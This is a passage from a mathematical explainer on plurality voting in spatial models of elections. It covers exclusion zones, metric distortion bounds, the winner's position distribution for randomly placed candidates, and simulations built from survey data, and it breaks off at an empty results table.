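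The winner's lead shrinks as its position becomes more extreme. The candidates at *x* and 1/2 split the voters between them equally, so the one at *x* finishes ahead only if the share *x* of voters to its left exceeds the share the centre candidate wins to the right of 1/2. The centre candidate's nearest rival on the right must therefore stand to the left of 1/2 + 2*x*. A candidate at 0.05 can beat one at 1/2 only if another stands between 0.5 and 0.6, and a candidate at 0.01 only if another stands between 0.5 and 0.52.

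The example still works if the positions shift slightly, though. If each of the four candidates moves by up to 0.01 in either direction, no share changes by more than one percentage point, so the candidate near 0.05, who started 2.5 points ahead of the runner-up, still wins.

### How far the winner can be from the voters

Exclusion zones describe which positions can win, but they don't measure how much worse off voters are with one winner than with another. A natural measure in the spatial model is the total distance from voters to the winner, compared with the smallest total distance from voters to any candidate in the race.

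With uniform voters, the average distance to a candidate at *p* is (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)/2. In the earlier example with candidates at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85, the average distance is 0.3725 to the plurality winner, D, and 0.26 to C, the closest candidate on average. The ratio of these distances is about 1.4. When the candidate at 0.05 beats one at 1/2, the ratio is about 1.8.

When voters are spread uniformly over an interval of length 1, plurality rule can elect almost anybody, but the winner's average distance from voters is at most twice that of a candidate at the centre. This is because the average distance is 1/4 at the centre and 1/2 at the edge.

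There is no such limit if voters may stand anywhere. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015), in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, define the metric distortion of a voting rule as the largest value this ratio can take over all arrangements of voters and candidates. The arrangements need not be on a line, and any measure of distance is allowed if it is symmetric and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. They prove that the distortion of plurality rule with *m* candidates is exactly 2*m* − 1.

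An example on a line, rescaled from one in Skowron and Elkind's *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences* (2017), shows that the ratio can be this large. There are *m* − 1 candidates at 0 and one at 1. A fraction 1/*m* of the voters stand at 1/2 or slightly to its right and vote for the candidate at 1. The other voters stand at 0 and split equally among the *m* − 1 candidates there, so each of those candidates also gets 1/*m* of the vote. One extra voter near 1/2 breaks the tie in favour of the candidate at 1.

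A fraction 1/*m* of the voters are at distance 1/2 from a candidate at 0 and the rest are at distance zero, so the average distance is 1/(2*m*). The winner is at distance 1/2 from that same fraction and 1 from the rest, for an average of (2*m* − 1)/(2*m*). The winner's average distance is therefore 2*m* − 1 times as large. With four candidates, the winner is on average seven times as far from the voters as the best candidate, and with ten, nineteen times as far.

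This is vote splitting in its purest form. With ten candidates, 90% of voters agree exactly with nine of them, and the tenth wins.

The ratio can't be any larger, and its limit depends on the winner's share of the vote. Suppose the winner, W, has a share *r* of the vote and is a distance *d* from the best candidate, O. Everybody who voted for W is at least as close to W as to O, and so is at least *d*/2 away from O. The average distance to O is therefore at least *rd*/2. Replacing O with W does not move the winner further from W's own voters, and it adds at most *d* to the distance for each of the others, so the average distance rises by at most (1 − *r*)*d*. That increase is at most 2(1 − *r*)/*r* times the average distance to O, so the ratio is at most 2/*r* − 1.

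With *m* candidates, a plurality winner has at least 1/*m* of the vote, so the winner's total distance from the voters is at most 2*m* − 1 times the best candidate's. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) uses the same steps to bound any candidate's total distance in terms of their number of first choices. The number of candidates matters only because it lets someone win with a small share. A winner with 40% of the vote can be at most four times as far from the voters as the best candidate, and one with a majority at most three times.

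The result is even worse for the median of the voters' distances to a candidate than for the total. Anshelevich and colleagues show that the ratio then has no upper limit with three or more candidates. In the example, more than half the voters are at distance 0 from the best candidate and at distance 1 from the winner.

### The best any rule can do

A distortion of 1 would mean always electing the best candidate, and no rule that works from rankings can achieve it. Suppose half the voters prefer candidate W, half prefer candidate X, and the rule picks W. X's supporters may all stand exactly where X does, while W's supporters stand halfway between the candidates, very slightly nearer to W. The voters' total distance to W is then almost three times their total distance to X. The same argument applies if the rule picks X, so no such rule can have a distortion below 3 unless it uses chance.

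With two candidates, 2*m* − 1 is also 3, so plurality rule does as well as any such rule can. With three candidates it is 5, and it rises by 2 with each additional candidate.

Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah showed in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020) that a rule can achieve a distortion of 3 for any number of candidates. Kizilkaya and Kempe later devised a simpler rule, Plurality Veto, which Cai, Frank and colleagues describe in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026). Each candidate starts with one point for each first-choice vote. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favourite candidate among those who still have points, and the last candidate to run out wins. In the example above, the voters at 0 would soon remove all the points of the candidate at 1, and one of the candidates at 0 would win.

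Cai and colleagues also note that a Condorcet winner is never more than three times as far from the voters, in total, as the best candidate. On a line, where a Condorcet winner always exists, electing that candidate therefore achieves the best possible bound. The Condorcet winner does not always have the smallest total distance, because a narrow majority with mild preferences can outvote a minority with strong ones.

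Plurality's poor result is partly due to its ballot, which records only first choices. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), reports Kempe's finding that if a rule uses only first choices and no chance, its distortion grows in proportion to the number of candidates, however it counts the votes.

A lottery using the same ballots avoids this growth. If one voter drawn at random decides the election, the average distance to the winner is always less than three times the minimum. In the example with *m* candidates, the candidate at 1 wins such a lottery with probability 1/*m*, and the expected ratio is 3 − 2/*m*. More elaborate lotteries based on full rankings do better. Cai and colleagues reach a worst-case ratio of 2.1248, and no lottery can guarantee less than about 2.1126. Few people would want to choose a government this way,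 but the comparison shows that most of the worst-case harm comes from always electing the candidate with the most votes.

### Are these fields contrived?

The candidates in these examples are placed deliberately to produce a bad result. Real candidates do not fill half the political spectrum at intervals of 0.0125, and nine candidates do not usually hold exactly the same views. The theorems show that extreme winners are possible, but not how often they occur.

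The objection is strongest against the distortion result. The value 2*m* − 1 is the worst ratio over every arrangement, including ones that would never occur. Anshelevich and colleagues find the same value for the Borda count, so if the worst case were a good guide to ordinary elections, plurality and Borda would be equally bad.

Cheng, Dughmi and Kempe test this in *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (2017) by drawing candidates at random from the electorate, so that none can choose where to stand. The Borda count's expected distortion then stays below a constant, however many candidates there are and however voters are distributed. In the worst electorates, plurality's expected distortion still grows in proportion to the number of candidates. So plurality's high distortion, unlike the Borda count's, does not depend on a contrived field of candidates.

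This only partly answers the objection, because Cheng and colleagues still allow the worst possible electorate. When voters are spread uniformly, the ratio stays below 2 for every rule. High ratios occur only when most voters are close together and a few are far away.

The objection has less force against the results on exclusion zones. They hold for uniformly distributed voters, not a specially chosen electorate, and the four-candidate example needs only two candidates near the centre and one towards each end, which is easy to imagine in a real election. The theorems refute the claim that having a moderate on the ballot always keeps extreme candidates from winning, and one realistic counterexample is enough to do that. Showing that plurality rule usually elects extreme candidates would take different evidence, beginning with where candidates tend to stand.

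## How often extreme candidates win when positions are drawn at random

When voters are spread evenly along a line and each candidate is equally likely to stand anywhere on it, plurality rule favours centrists when few candidates run, but not when very many do. This bias is almost as strong with three candidates as with two, but weak with a dozen.

Random positions are a neutral starting point because they aren't chosen to produce a bad result. Candidates would be random draws from the electorate if citizens decided whether to run for reasons unrelated to their views. Extreme candidates win at different rates when voters and candidates cluster, but only uniform distributions have exact answers.

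A useful measure of centrist bias is the variance of the winner's position, which here is the average squared distance from the centre. The average distance from uniformly distributed voters to a candidate at *p* is 1/4 + (*p* − 1/2)², so over many elections the average distance from voters to winners is 1/4 plus the variance. If a lottery chose the winner, the variance would be 1/12, or about 0.083, and the average distance would be 1/3.

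### Two candidates

With two candidates, the one nearer the centre wins, so the winner is outside the interval from *x* to 1 − *x* only if both candidates are. Each candidate is outside it with probability 2*x*, so both are with probability 4*x*². By symmetry, the winner is to the left of *x* with half that probability, 2*x*². Tomlinson and colleagues use this argument in their 2024 study of candidates who copy earlier winners.

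The density of the winner's position measures how likely the winner is to stand near a given point. It is 4*x*, the slope of 2*x*², on the left half of the line and 4(1 − *x*) on the right half. A random candidate's position has density 1 everywhere. The winner's density rises from 0 at the edges to 1 at 1/4 and 3/4 and peaks at 2 in the centre, so the winner comes from the middle half of the line three times in four.

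The variance is

2 ∫₀^{1/2} 4*x*(1/2 − *x*)² d*x* = 1/24,

which is half that of a random candidate. The average distance from the centre falls from 1/4 to 1/6.

### Three candidates

Tomlinson and colleagues work out the three-candidate case in their 2023 paper. The density of the winner's position is

*x*²/2 + 4*x* for *x* from 0 to 1/3,

−13*x*² + 13*x* − 3/2 for *x* from 1/3 to 1/2,

and the right half of the line mirrors the left.

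To derive this, we fix candidate X at a point *x* in the left half. The two rivals' positions form a point in a unit square, with every point equally likely, so X's chance of winning is the area of the region where X gets the most votes. The calculation depends on which side of X the rivals stand.

If both rivals are to the left of X, X gets every voter from *x* to 1, which is at least half the electorate, and wins. This happens with probability *x*².

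If the rivals are on opposite sides, at *l* and *r*, X gets (*r* − *l*)/2. X beats the left rival if *r* is greater than *x* + 2*l*, and the right rival if *r* is greater than 1 − (*x* − *l*)/2. When *x* is at most 1/3, the second condition implies the first, so X wins if the right rival is in the last (*x* − *l*)/2 of the line. Integrating this length over *l* from 0 to *x* gives *x*²/4. Either rival may be the left one, so the probability that X wins with rivals on opposite sides is twice that, or *x*²/2.

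If both rivals are to the right, at *m* and then *r*, X gets (*x* + *m*)/2 of the vote. X wins if *r* is between 2 − *x* − 2*m* and *m* + 2*x*. These conditions define a polygon in the square, and its area, doubled for the same reason, is 4*x*/3 − 4*x*²/3.

Above 1/3 some of the boundary lines cross, so different conditions apply and the formulas change.

| Where the two rivals stand | X's chance, *x* up to 1/3 | X's chance, *x* from 1/3 to 1/2 |
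|---|---|---|
| Both to the left | *x*² | *x*² |
| One on each side | *x*²/2 | −1/6 + *x* − *x*² |
| Both to the right | 4*x*/3 − 4*x*²/3 | −1/3 + 10*x*/3 − 13*x*²/3 |
| Total | 4*x*/3 + *x*²/6 | −1/2 + 13*x*/3 − 13*x*²/3 |

Any of the three candidates could be the one at *x*, so multiplying the totals by 3 gives the density.

With three candidates, the distribution of the winner's position is very close to the two-candidate one. On the outer thirds of the line, the density is 4*x* + *x*²/2, where *x* is the distance from the nearer end. The two-candidate density there is 4*x*, and the extra term never exceeds 1/18. The density still peaks at the centre, but at 7/4 instead of 2. The winner comes from the middle third of the line 54% of the time, compared with 56% for two candidates and 33% for a candidate picked at random. The variance is 23/540, or about 0.0426, against 0.0417 with two candidates.

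So a three-way plurality race has a clear centrist bias, almost as strong as that of a two-way race. Adding a third candidate tends to bring the most central candidate closer to the centre, to an average distance of 1/8 and a variance of 1/40 (0.025), but it doesn't make plurality winners more moderate. IRV achieves most of the possible improvement, with a variance of 25/864 (about 0.029) for the winner's position.

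### Extreme winners when a moderate was available

A random candidate stands outside the interval from 1/6 to 5/6 one time in three. With two candidates, the winner is outside it only if both are, which has probability 1/9. With three candidates under plurality rule, integrating the winner's density over both ends gives a probability of 73/648, or about 11%. For four candidates, the same method gives a density of 4*x* + 4*x*² − 14*x*³/3 near the left edge and a probability of 473/3888, or about 12%.

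| Candidates | Random candidate outside | Plurality winner outside | All candidates outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 11.3% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 12.2% | 1.2% |

The last column also gives the figure for IRV, since the interval from 1/6 to 5/6 is an exclusion zone under that rule. With three candidates, the figure is 1/27.

Under plurality voting, the share of extreme winners hardly changes as candidates are added, but the reason they win does. With two candidates, every extreme winner beats someone at least as extreme, so no voting rule could have elected a moderate. With three, extreme winners who face no moderate account for only 3.7 of the 11.3 points. The other two thirds beat a moderate, as do nine in ten extreme winners with four candidates.

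In small fields, plurality rule therefore favours moderates much more than a lottery would, but it falls further short of the most moderate result possible as the number of candidates grows.

### Four, five and a hundred candidates

The method for three candidates extends in principle to any number. The positions of *k* candidates form a point in a *k*-dimensional cube. For a given left-to-right order, one candidate has more votes than another when a linear inequality in the positions holds, so the arrangements in which a particular candidate wins form a solid with flat faces. The winner's density at *x* comes from the size of the slices through these solids where the winner's position is *x*. Tomlinson and colleagues show that this density consists of polynomial pieces of degree at most *k* − 1. But the number of corners on each solid may grow exponentially with *k*, so the exact calculation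 soon becomes impractical.

They therefore simulated a million random elections for each of three, four and five candidates, and 100,000 elections with a hundred candidates. The results for three candidates match the exact density, which has one broad peak at the centre. With more candidates, the peak splits into two humps, one on each side of the centre, which move outwards as the number of candidates grows. With a hundred candidates, the distribution is almost flat over most of the line, and the humps are near its ends.

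The peak in the winner's distribution first splits in two with four candidates. The exact density is then 43/30, or about 1.43, at the centre and about 1.49 at 0.4 and 0.6, so the exact centre is no longer the most likely position for the winner. The dip is small, and a winner near the centre is still far more likely than one near the edge.

The dip comes from flanking, which means having rivals on both sides. A candidate at 1/2 has every rival on the same side with probability (1/2)^(*k* − 2), and then wins with more than half the vote. This probability is 1 with two candidates, 1/2 with three and 1/4 with four. A flanked candidate at the centre can still win if the nearest rivals are far enough away, but this adds only about 8 percentage points with three candidates and 11 with four. With two, three and four candidates, a candidate at the centre therefore wins 100%, 58% and 36% of the time,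 compared with 50%, 33% and 25% for an average candidate, so the advantage of the centre shrinks as candidates are added.

When every candidate stands between 1/4 and 3/4, only the leftmost or rightmost can win. Tomlinson and colleagues use this in their 2024 study to show that the winner's density at the centre is exactly *k*(1/2)^(*k* − 2) times the density of candidates there, where *k* is the number of candidates. The multiplier is 2 with two candidates, 3/2 with three, 1 with four, 5/8 with five and 3/8 with six. A candidate at the centre is therefore more likely to win than average in a field of two or three, exactly as likely in a field of four, and less likely in a field of five or more.

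The switch between four and five candidates also appears when candidates repeatedly copy the positions of past winners. Over many rounds of copying, candidates gather at the centre if up to four run in each election, but not if five or more do. A single election with five candidates spread over the whole line still has a centrist bias. In simulated elections of that kind, the variance of the winner's position is about 0.046 with four candidates, 0.052 with five and 0.072 with ten, compared with 0.083 for a random candidate.

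The humps move outwards because a candidate does best with few rivals on the outer side but enough voters there. In a small field, a candidate has to be fairly central to have enough voters on that side, but in a large field everyone's share is small, so a narrow strip of voters at the edge is enough.

The average vote share at each position behaves similarly. Tomlinson and colleagues note that mathematicians had already calculated this average for a guessing game in which players try to name the number closest to a random target. The target corresponds to a random voter, and the guesses correspond to candidates. In a large field of *k* candidates, the average share is highest at about 2/(*k* + 1) from each edge, which is 0.02 with a hundred candidates. The most likely position for a winner is slightly different, because a candidate's position also affects rivals' shares and winning depends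 on more than a candidate's average share.

### A randomly broken stick

For larger fields, it helps to look at the gaps between candidates. A field of *k* candidates divides the line into *n* = *k* + 1 gaps, counting the two at the ends, just as *k* random breaks divide a stick into *n* pieces. By the share formulas, the winner depends only on the lengths of these gaps.

The lengths of the pieces of the stick are easy to handle because they have the same joint distribution as *n* independent exponential random numbers with mean 1, each divided by the total of all *n*. Before the division, each number exceeds *y* with probability e^(−*y*).

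With three candidates, there are four gaps, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from left to right. The middle candidate gets (*b* + *c*)/2 and the leftmost gets *a* + *b*/2, so the middle candidate finishes ahead if *c* is more than twice *a*. Similarly, the middle candidate beats the rightmost if *b* is more than twice *d*. One exponential number is more than twice another with probability 1/3. The two conditions involve different gaps, so they are independent, and the middle candidate wins with probability 1/9. The centrist bias here therefore comes mostly from the other eight ninths of elections, when one of the two outer candidates wins, usually the one with more room on the outer side.

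The same representation gives the size of the winning share in a large field. The expected number of gaps longer than *y* times the average is roughly *n*e^(−*y*), which is 1 when *y* is log *n* (the natural logarithm). So the largest gap should be about log *n* times the average length, and Pinelis (2019), in *Order statistics on the spacings between order statistics for the uniform distribution*, confirms this for its expected length.

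A flanked candidate's vote depends on two neighbouring gaps, not one. The chance that two exponential numbers add up to more than *y* is (1 + *y*)e^(−*y*). If we set

*y* = log *n* + log log *n* + *t*,

then *n* times this chance approaches e^(−*t*) as *n* grows. In a large field, then, the expected number of neighbouring pairs longer than *y*/*n* is about e^(−*t*). If the pairs were independent, the chance of having none would be about e^(−e^(−*t*)), a formula known as the Gumbel distribution, which often describes the largest of many random quantities.

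The pairs are not quite independent, since neighbouring pairs share a gap. *On the weak limit law of the maximal uniform k-spacing* (Mijatović and Vysotsky, 2015) shows that this dependence does not matter in the limit. The proof uses a 1954 theorem about sequences in which only nearby terms depend on each other. The theorem applies because, in the limit, a pair that overlaps a very long pair is unlikely to be very long itself.

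Since votes are half the length of the pair, the winning share should be close to

(log *n* + log log *n*)/2*n*.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove this for elections, accounting for the two outermost candidates, whose vote shares follow a different formula. The random variation around this value is small, of order 1/*n*.

With a hundred candidates, *n* is 101 and the formula gives about 3%, so the winner needs only about three times the average candidate's 1%. The winning share is usually between about 2.5% and 4.5%.

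### Bending the line into a circle

These facts lead to a proof that the winner's position becomes uniform. The result would be immediate if the line had no ends. Suppose voters are spread evenly around a circle of circumference 1, *k* candidates stand at random points on it, and everyone votes for the nearest candidate. Nobody is outermost on a circle, so every candidate's vote share is half the sum of the two gaps beside them. Rotating all the candidates by the same angle gives an equally likely arrangement, with the winner rotated by that angle. The winner's position is therefore exactly uniform for any number of candidates.

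Cutting the circle at one point and straightening it gives the line from 0 to 1. The cut falls in the gap between two candidates, who become the leftmost and the rightmost on the line. These two split the voters in that gap equally on the circle, but on the line each gets the voters on their own side of the cut. The other candidates' shares don't change, because they keep the same neighbours. The winner can therefore change only if one of the two candidates beside the cut wins on the circle or on the line.

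This is unlikely in a large field. Before or after the cut, the leftmost and rightmost candidates can get votes only from the stretch that runs across the cut between the second candidate from the left end and the second from the right end. Tomlinson and colleagues show that the probability that this stretch is shorter than log *k*/(2*k*) approaches 1 as *k* grows. The winning share is almost certainly larger than log *k*/(2*k*), because its formula has an additional log log *n* term. So the winner on the line is almost certainly the winner on the circle, and the distribution of the winner's position on the line approaches uniform.

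Plurality rule therefore has no moderating effect, even a probabilistic one. For any central interval, as the number of candidates grows, the chance that the winner falls outside it approaches the share of the line outside it rather than zero. For the interval from 1/6 to 5/6, that share is 1/3.

The largest gap between random points is also the same on a circle as on a line at this scale. *Limiting distribution of the maximal distance between random points on a circle* (2014) obtains the same Gumbel limit for a circle as Mijatović and Vysotsky give for a line.

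### How slowly the limit arrives

The proof needs very large fields. The bound on the stretch across the cut relies on at least two candidates standing within log *k*/4*k* of each edge. The chance that at most one candidate is within a distance *y* of a given edge is

(1 − *y*)^*k* + *ky*(1 − *y*)^(*k* − 1).

At *y* = log *k*/4*k*, the bound is 68% with a hundred candidates and still 14% with a million. It goes to zero as the number of candidates grows, but it is uninformative for a field of a hundred.

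The outermost candidates have an advantage because they get all the votes between themselves and the edge, while neighbouring candidates split the votes between them. In the exponential approximation, the leftmost candidate's share exceeds *z*/*n* with probability 2e^(−*z*) − e^(−2*z*). With a hundred candidates, the winner gets 3.3% of the vote on average, and the leftmost candidate exceeds that about 7% of the time. The two outermost candidates together therefore win about 14% of elections, compared with 2% in a lottery. When they win, they typically stand about 0.03 from the edge, which is where the two humps are.

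Somewhere above a dozen candidates, the bias towards the centre becomes a slight bias towards the extremes, which then disappears as the number of candidates grows further. With a hundred random candidates, the winner is outside the middle two thirds of the line slightly more often than a random candidate is. The chance that one of the two outermost candidates wins falls roughly in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of candidates, and is only about 1% with ten thousand candidates.

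### Fields of three to ten

A ballot for a single office is much more likely to have three to ten candidates than a hundred, and the limit describes such small fields poorly. With three or four random candidates, plurality winners are nearly as central as the winners of two-way races. With ten, most of the difference between plurality and a lottery is gone, and the variance of the winner's position is 0.072, about six sevenths of a random candidate's.

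With ten candidates, the plurality winner's average distance from voters is about 0.32, hardly better than the 0.33 for a candidate chosen by lottery. The most central of the ten is on average only 0.254 from voters, almost as close as the 0.25 of a candidate at the exact centre, so the ballot nearly always includes an excellent candidate by this measure. All ten candidates fall outside the middle two thirds only about once in 59,000 elections, so practically every extreme winner in a field of that size defeats at least one moderate.

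In the limit, the winner's position is uniformly distributed along the line, so the winner is in the middle two thirds two times in three, and extreme candidates don't usually win. The randomness is entirely in where the candidates stand, and the winner is fixed once their positions are. With many candidates, the winner is the one with the largest combined gap to the neighbours on either side, and when candidates stand at random, that candidate is almost as likely to be in one part of the line as in another. The result depends on positions being uniform as well as random, because if more candidates stood in some parts of the line than in others, the largest gaps would tend to be where candidates are scarce.

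## Polarised voters, crowded centres and simulations built from surveys

A candidate with a wide gap between rivals wins many votes only if many voters are in it. When voters and candidates are unevenly spread, the winner's position depends on the density of each, and in a large field the two densities combine into a single ratio.

### Voters per candidate

The following derivation is heuristic. Suppose *n* candidates take independent random positions. Let *f*(*x*) be the density of voters at *x* and *g*(*x*) the density of candidates. A short interval of length *h* around *x* then contains a share *f*(*x*)*h* of the voters and about *ng*(*x*)*h* candidates, and the gaps between neighbouring candidates there are approximately exponentially distributed with mean 1/(*ng*(*x*)).

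In a large field the gaps beside a flanked candidate at *x* are so short that the density of voters hardly changes across them, so the share is roughly half their combined width times *f*(*x*):

share ≈ [*f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)] × (*E*₁ + *E*₂)/2*n*,

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are independent exponential numbers with mean 1. The random part has the same distribution everywhere on the line. Position matters only through *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*), which is the number of voters per candidate near *x*, relative to the average for the whole field.

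If voters and candidates follow the same distribution, this ratio is 1 everywhere. Every candidate has about the same chance of winning, so the winner's position has the same distribution as the voters'. The uniform limit is the case where that distribution is flat. For voters who judge distance by percentile, the general result follows from the uniform one, because voters and candidates are both uniform over percentiles. Plain distance should give the same limit, since the two measures are nearly equivalent over very short gaps.

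If the ratio of voters to candidates varies, winners come from where it is highest. Where the ratio is *r*, the largest share is about *r* times (log *n* + log log *n*)/2*n*. Differences between regions are therefore of order (log *n*)/*n*, and they increasingly outweigh the random variation, which is of order 1/*n*, as *n* grows.

Suppose voters are uniform, but the density of candidates is 1.5 in the middle half of the line and 0.5 outside it. Three quarters of the candidates are in the middle half, where the ratio of voter density to candidate density is 2/3. In the two outer quarters the ratio is 2. With a hundred candidates, the approximation predicts that the winner comes from the outer quarters in well over 90% of elections. If we reverse the densities, the middle half has only a quarter of the candidates but a ratio of 2, and the winner comes from there just as often.

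The voters and the voting rule are the same in both cases, but plurality strongly favours moderates when few of them run and strongly disfavours them when many do. A centrist bias can therefore come entirely from which candidates run.

The effect can be slow to appear when the ratio varies little. If the ratio were 10% higher in one half of the line than in the other, the chance of a winner from the less favoured half would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*n*^0.1, so a thousand times as many candidates would only halve it.

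### The same candidates in a three-way race

Three candidates are far too few for this approximation, and with three the result can be the opposite. In their 2024 study, Tomlinson and colleagues prove a bound for three-candidate races with uniform voters that holds for any candidate distribution symmetric about the centre. If a fraction *F* of candidates stand to the left of some point in the left half of the line, the winner stands there with probability at most

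3*F*/4 + *F*³,

which is less than *F* whenever *F* is below 1/2. The proof adds up cases in which a more central candidate must win. For example, if two candidates stand to the left of *x* and the third stands between 1/2 and 1 − *x*, the third gets more than half the vote.

In the pool with a crowded middle, one candidate in eight comes from the left quarter of the line. The bound then limits that quarter to 9.6% of the winners of three-way races, so the two outer quarters together supply at most 19% of the winners, compared with 25% of the candidates. The same pool therefore favours centrists in three-way races but produces overwhelmingly extreme winners in races with a hundred candidates.

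### Crowded centres in the first simulations

Political scientists had found by simulation that a crowded centre hurts moderates long before anyone proved results like these. Chamberlin and Cohen (1978), in *Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory*, used computer-generated elections to compare how often four voting rules elect the Condorcet winner. They gave voters and candidates positions in a space of issues and had each voter rank the candidates by distance, whereas earlier work had often assumed an "impartial culture", in which each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, extended the method to seven rules. He drew the positions of voters and candidates from normal distributions, and varied the number of issues and how widely candidates were spread compared with voters.

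Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reprints figures from the 1978 article and from a later book by Merrill. These figures are for plurality's Condorcet efficiency, the percentage of Condorcet winners it elects, in electorates of 1,000 voters.

| Simulation | Candidates bunched | Candidates as spread out as voters | Candidates more spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamberlin and Cohen, 4 candidates, 4 issues | 27% | 33% | 70% |
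| Merrill, 5 candidates, 2 issues | 27% | 61% | – |
| Merrill, 5 candidates, 4 issues | 42% | 81% | – |

"Bunched" means candidates are 0.4 times as spread out as voters in the first row and half as spread out in the other two. Merrill's rows are for electorates in which voters' views on different issues are uncorrelated. Choosing a candidate at random would elect the Condorcet winner 25% of the time with four candidates and 20% with five, so plurality with bunched candidates does little better than chance in the first two rows.

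Bunching also makes plurality favour outlying candidates. Chamberlin and Cohen found that, with four bunched candidates, plurality elected the one nearest the centre of the electorate 23% of the time and the one farthest away 38% of the time. A random choice would pick each 25% of the time.

Merrill's other measure, social-utility efficiency, is 100% if a voting rule always elects the candidate with the highest average utility for voters, and 0% if its winners are no better on average than randomly chosen candidates. Plurality scored between 64% and 93% when candidates were as spread out as voters, and between −1% and 52% when they were half as spread out. The two lowest scores, −1% and 0%, came from electorates in which voters' views on different issues were correlated.

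The ratio of voters to candidates points the same way. On a line with normally distributed voters, and candidates half as spread out, it is

0.5e^(1.5*x*²),

where *x* is the distance from the centre in standard deviations of the voters. There are 0.5 voters per candidate at the centre, relative to the average, and about 2.2 one standard deviation away, and the ratio keeps rising further out. If candidates are more spread out than voters, the ratio is highest at the centre instead. Four or five candidates are not a large field, so this explains only the direction of the results.

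Both sets of simulations show an effect in that direction, but its size differs. With four issues and candidates as spread out as voters, plurality elected 33% of Condorcet winners in one and 81% in the other, so none of these percentages is a good estimate for real elections. The size of the electorate matters too. With 21 voters, Chamberlin and Cohen found that plurality elected 59% of Condorcet winners even when candidates were bunched.

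### Polarised electorates

A centrist can also lose to distant rivals if most voters are far from the centre. A candidate at 0.5 beats rivals at 0.1 and 0.9 when voters are uniformly distributed, but may not when voters are polarised. To see how polarisation changes this race, we can draw voters from a Beta(*α*, *α*) distribution, which is symmetric with density proportional to [*x*(1 − *x*)]^(*α* − 1). Voters are uniform when *α* is 1, concentrated in the middle when it is larger, and concentrated at the ends when it is smaller.

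| Electorate | Voters in the middle half of the line | Vote for the candidate at 0.5 | Vote for each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| *α* = 2 (moderate) | 69% | 57% | 22% |
| *α* = 1 (uniform) | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| *α* = 1/2 (polarised) | 33% | 26% | 37% |

In the polarised electorate the centrist comes last, but would still beat either rival alone with 63%.

Polarisation does not always change the winner. In the four-candidate field, Tomlinson and colleagues find that D, at 0.85, also wins under plurality when the electorate is polarised.

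In their 2023 paper, they also simulate elections with 30 candidates, drawing voters and candidates from the same Beta distribution. They run 100,000 elections for each value of *α*. When the distribution is uniform, candidates with arbitrarily extreme positions can win under plurality. IRV prevents this unless voters are too polarised.

Because voters and candidates have the same distribution in these simulations, the number of voters per candidate is the same everywhere. In a large field, plurality winners should therefore be about as polarised as the voters. About a third of winners would come from the middle half of the line at *α* = 1/2, and about 69% at *α* = 2.

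Polarised voters and polarised candidates have different effects, and this design cannot separate them. If voters were polarised but candidates were evenly spread, the number of voters per candidate would be highest near the ends, and elections with many candidates would produce even more extreme winners. If candidates were more polarised than voters, the ratio would be highest in the centre and moderates would do well. Information about the electorate alone is therefore not enough to predict how extreme plurality winners will be.

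### Elections generated from survey ratings

Simulations can use voters' preferences from surveys instead of inventing them. Merrill and Tideman (1991), in *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, used "feeling thermometer" ratings of candidates from US presidential election surveys from 1972 to 1984. They treated each rating as the candidate's utility to that voter, so they didn't have to assume that voters and candidates can be placed on a line. Average utility was very similar for the winners under approval voting, where voters may support any number of candidates, and under a Condorcet rule. It was significantly lower for plurality winners when everyone voted sincerely.

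Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) compared 54 voting rules on elections generated from two sources of survey data, two spatial models and two older models based on random rankings. Most rules had very similar scores for electing the candidate with the highest total utility, but plurality was one of a few that did poorly, along with picking a random voter's favourite. The results differed little between the ways of generating elections.

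These studies measure how much voters like the winner, not how extreme the winner is, so a popular extremist would score higher than an unpopular moderate. But they suggest that plurality's low scores in the spatial models are not merely a result of putting voters on a line.

Plurality's best result in simulations built from survey data is for three-candidate elections, where it elected the Condorcet winner 95% of the time. Accurate Democracy cites this finding by Tideman, which is reported in Merrill's book. The other rules tested all did better, and plurality elects the Condorcet winner less often as more candidates run. Still, 95% is much higher than any figure in the spatial simulations above, which had four or five candidates.

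### State electorates on a line

Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, built a one-dimensional electorate for each US state from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey with more than 50,000 respondents. They divided a line from −0.5 to 0.5 into five equal stretches and placed people by party identification, with strong Democrats at the left end, strong Republicans at the right end, weaker partisans next to them and people who leaned to neither party in the middle. Most of the resulting electorates have two peaks near the ends. For each simulated election, they chose four voters at random as the candidates, because Alaska's elections have four finalists.

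They asked whether IRV or a Condorcet rule elects candidates closer to the median voter, and the Condorcet rule did so in most states. In a later study, *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) also report results for plurality. They doubt that a strong party identity is the same as an extreme position, since someone far to the left may feel little attachment to the Democrats, so they place voters on a seven-point scale by how liberal or conservative the voters say they are.

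This gives most states three peaks, one liberal, one middle-of-the-road and one conservative. To study polarisation, the researchers also make a two-peaked version of each electorate by moving many middle-of-the-road voters to the left or right according to their party. They simulate 100,000 elections for each combination of state (or the District of Columbia), electorate version, field size (three or four candidates) and voter behaviour (six models).

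In the ideal model, everybody votes, ranks every candidate and knows exactly where the candidates stand. Four other models each change one of these assumptions:

- Some voters leave distant candidates off their ballots.
- Some voters shorten their ballots at random.
- People vote only if a candidate stands within 0.14 of them, which gives a turnout of mostly 60–70% in three-candidate elections.
- Each voter misjudges each candidate's position by up to 0.14 in either direction.

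The sixth and fullest model combines leaving out distant candidates, abstention and misjudged positions. McCune and colleagues call it "most realistic", but say they do not know whether it is.

The following table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter in two-peaked electorates.

| Electorate and field | Model | Plurality | IRV | Condorcet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
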